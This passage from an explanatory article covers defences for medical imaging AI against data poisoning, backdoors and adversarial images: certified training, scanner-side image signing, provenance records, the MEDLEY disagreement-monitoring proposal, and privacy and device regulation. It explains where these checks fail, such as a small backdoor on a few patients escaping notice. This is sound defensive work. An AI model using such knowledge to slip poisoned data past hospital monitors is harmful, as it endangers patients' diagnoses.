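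CRFL clips the global model and adds noise to it, and can certify that some predictions are safe from backdoors of limited strength. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it on everyday photographs, its accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. A hospital could hardly accept such a large loss of accuracy to prevent an attack that may never happen, so server-side clipping with a generous limit seems more practical for now.

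## Image signing, monitoring and legal requirements

A hospital can also protect a model without changing it, by checking that each image is the one the scanner produced and by keeping enough records to trace a bad training example to its source.

### Signing images at the scanner

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash, a short code computed from the image, as soon as they create each image. Software can recompute the hash just before the model reads the image and compare the two. A mismatch would reveal adversarial noise or a forged tumour added in between, however well hidden.

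An attacker who can replace the stored hash can simply compute a new one for the altered image. A digital signature prevents this by using a secret key that only the scanner holds. In RSA, a common method, the scanner turns the hash $h$ into a signature $s$, and anyone can turn it back:

$$s = h^d \bmod n, \qquad h = s^e \bmod n$$

The numbers $n$ and $e$ are public, $d$ is secret, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. With $n$ = 33, $e$ = 3 and $d$ = 7, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, and the check turns 16 back into 4. If someone alters the image and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch reveals the change. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so an attacker can't work out $d$ from the public numbers.

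The DICOM standard has had an optional format for digital signatures for more than twenty years. A signature can cover selected parts of a file, such as the pixels and scanner details, so staff can correct a misspelt name without invalidating the signature. DICOM also has optional rules for encrypted connections, which protect an image while it is being sent. A signature stays with the file and can still be checked years later.

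It is unclear how many hospitals sign their images. In the 2019 CT-GAN study, the archive supplier said its hospitals did not even encrypt their internal traffic, so signing was probably rare there.

Signing also works only if the software rejects unsigned images, because an attacker could otherwise delete the signature. A hospital with years of unsigned scans can't apply that rule to its whole archive at once. Compressing or resizing an image changes its pixels and breaks the signature, so the software has to check the original and then prepare the model's copy itself. An attacker can still alter that copy if the software leaves it in a shared folder.

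Signing cannot detect tampering that happens before an image is signed. A patch on the lens of a retinal camera becomes part of the original photograph, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that hashing at capture would not catch it. A compromised scanner can also sign a forged image. Signing does not prevent label flipping either, because a valid signature does not show that the diagnosis attached to the image is correct.

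Finlayson and colleagues also suggest having an independent party process the raw images when payment depends on them, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer can manipulate them. They compare this to the federal rules on how American laboratories handle samples. They expect such a system to be very hard to standardise across health care, but it seems easier to justify for a billion-dollar drug trial than for every chest X-ray.

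### Tracing the training data

The equivalent protection for training data is a provenance record of which machine produced each image, who labelled it, and who changed it afterwards. Suppose an audit finds 20 wrongly labelled X-rays, and the records show that the same account labelled 18 of them. The hospital can then check everything else from that account and retrain the model without that account's data. Without those records, it might have to recheck the whole collection. Abtahi and colleagues note that hospital archives often lack such records.

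Abtahi and colleagues describe insiders whose job includes adding data, so access control can't keep them out, but it can limit what one person can do alone. For example, a hospital could stop the person who uploads an image from also setting its label, and require a second person to approve each new batch for training.

A hospital that develops its own model still needs all of these measures. Abtahi and colleagues point out that hospital staff can poison an in-house model just as easily as a commercial one, and that a hospital usually has fewer security specialists than a large vendor. An in-house model also depends on outside components, such as pretrained networks.

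A hospital that retrains its model should keep the earlier versions. Running the old and new versions on the same patients' images shows which diagnoses have changed, and the hospital can then train a third version without the newest data to see whether that data caused the change. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the images contain the trigger, and it won't help if the poisoning began before the oldest version was trained.

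### Looking for disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues extend this idea in a proposal called MEDLEY. A hospital would run several models on each case, including products from different vendors and earlier versions of the same product. The software would show where the models disagree instead of averaging their answers, and staff would investigate unusual patterns.

Abtahi and colleagues write that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. The hospital would therefore first measure the usual rate of disagreement, then look for a sudden increase, particularly in one group of patients or around one type of decision.

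Counting disagreements between two models by patient group could reveal an attack that the overall total would hide. As a rough example, suppose two models read 100,000 X-rays a year and normally disagree on 4%, or 4,000. One group has 2,000 of the X-rays and about 80 of the disagreements. Poisoned data then makes one model miss 30 cases of pneumonia in that group that both models would previously have found. The overall total rises to 4,030, which nobody would notice because chance alone typically moves it by about 60. The group's count rises from 80 to 110, while chance typically moves it by only about 9, so a hospital that checked that group would probably see the problem. If an attacker instead used a backdoor on five patients, the increase would be too small to stand out from normal variation in either count.

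The proposal also needs models that fail in different ways. According to Abtahi and colleagues, it suggests a targeted problem if one vendor's model disagrees with the others, and a real change in patients or practice if different models agree with each other but not with their older versions. But in their supply-chain scenario, one poisoned foundation model affects 50 to 200 institutions. If several vendors had updated their products with that model, the products could all make the same mistake, and the hospital would interpret their agreement as a real change.

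Abtahi and colleagues label every MEDLEY configuration "unvalidated" and say the method needs testing before any clinical use. They have not measured the cost of running so many models, how many alerts the method would produce, or what share would be false alarms. Comparing a model with its own previous version is the cheapest part of the proposal and looks like the best place to start.

They also recommend models whose intermediate results people can check. Their example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, so an anatomically impossible result would stand out. However, a poisoned model could place the landmarks in positions that are possible but wrong.

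### Does privacy law prevent detection?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps poisoners avoid detection. In their clearest example, hundreds of recruits recite scripted symptoms to doctors. Each visit looks genuine, so the hospital could discover the pattern only by comparing many patients' records. They say that the law restricts such comparisons without consent or a clear legal basis, and that the evidence needed to establish that basis would have to come from the comparison itself.

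They partly withdraw this claim in their own article, accepting that both HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its broader European counterpart, allow data processing for health care operations and security. They conclude that the obstacles are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

The legal difficulty may be smaller still for work inside one American hospital. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records for its own operations, including quality assessment and fraud detection, without asking each patient. Abtahi and colleagues list approval by a research ethics board among the conditions, but that applies to research, not to routine quality work. Checking for poisoned records also fits well with a hospital's duties under HIPAA's Security Rule to protect electronic records from improper alteration and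 to review activity in its systems regularly.

HIPAA allows one hospital to give another identifiable records for quality assessment or fraud detection only if both have had a relationship with the patient. Hospitals could instead compare de-identified data or counts, such as how often two models disagree in each age group.

The GDPR is stricter about health data and requires a hospital to have both a general legal basis and a specific exception for sensitive data. One exception covers the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, but it depends on EU or national law, so whether it applies can differ between countries. Abtahi and colleagues also cite "legitimate interests" as a legal basis, but public authorities can't use it for their official tasks, so a public hospital would usually have to rely on its legal duties or public role.

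The GDPR rule that Abtahi and colleagues cite restricts decisions made solely by a machine, and consent is not the only exception. They overstate it when they write that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with significant effects. Software that automatically refused a patient an appointment might make such a decision, but software that flags a record for an employee to check before training normally does not.

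The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Poisoning aimed at one ethnic group would look like bias, so the same check could expose it. The permission doesn't cover passing the data to other parties, so comparisons between hospitals remain difficult.

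### What regulators require

The table separates the binding rules for medical devices from the recommendations, as of October 2026.

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US device law, section 524B | Binding | Plans for fixing vulnerabilities, security updates, list of software components |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Recommendation | Threat modelling, security testing |
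| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Draft recommendation | Evidence and risk management over the life of an AI device |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Information security, protection against unauthorised access |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Due to bind most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and security, including data poisoning and adversarial examples |

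None of these sets a robustness test that every model must pass, or a minimum accuracy under attack.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies section 524B to new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer has to show that it can find and fix security flaws, but the section doesn't mention adversarial examples. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains how to meet the requirement. A manufacturer may meet it in another way, but can expect questions from reviewers if it ignores the guidance.

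The FDA's draft on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more specific, and its discussion of cybersecurity includes data poisoning and attacks on a model's inputs. But in mid-July 2026 its web page was still labelled "Draft" and "Not for implementation". An FDA agenda from earlier that year listed the final version as a lower priority.

The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned changes to AI devices. A manufacturer describes future updates in the plan and can then make them without a new application each time. This makes a poisoned model easier to repair, but every retraining is another chance to poison it, so the plan should include a comparison of each retrained model with the previous version.

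Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. As Abtahi and colleagues note, the Act has no specific requirements for adversarial testing, but a developer could hardly show that its measures against these attacks work without testing them.

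Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, keeps them in that category but postpones the duties that come with it from August 2027 to August 2028. Manufacturers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the new date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A classifier first sold in July 2028 could therefore reach new hospitals for years without having to meet Article 15.

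By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already gives equal or better protection than the AI Act, and it may then limit the matching parts of the Act, including Article 15. The Medical Device Regulation has only general security requirements and doesn't name data poisoning or adversarial examples, so it would be difficult to call its protection against these attacks equivalent to Article 15's.

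The Omnibus took machinery out of the direct scope of most of the Act's high-risk rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A separate Commission proposal would do the same for medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to these devices directly. Manufacturers preparing for 2028 can't yet be sure that Article 15 will apply to them in its present form.

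Companies also don't know exactly what they would have to prove. Technical standards are supposed to define words such as "appropriate" in measurable terms, and their late arrival was one reason for the postponement. Until they do, one company could test its model against changes of one grey level and another against changes of eight, and both could describe their models as robust. A useful standard would set the perturbation budget for each type of image and require testing with adaptive attacks and separate tests for poisoned training data.
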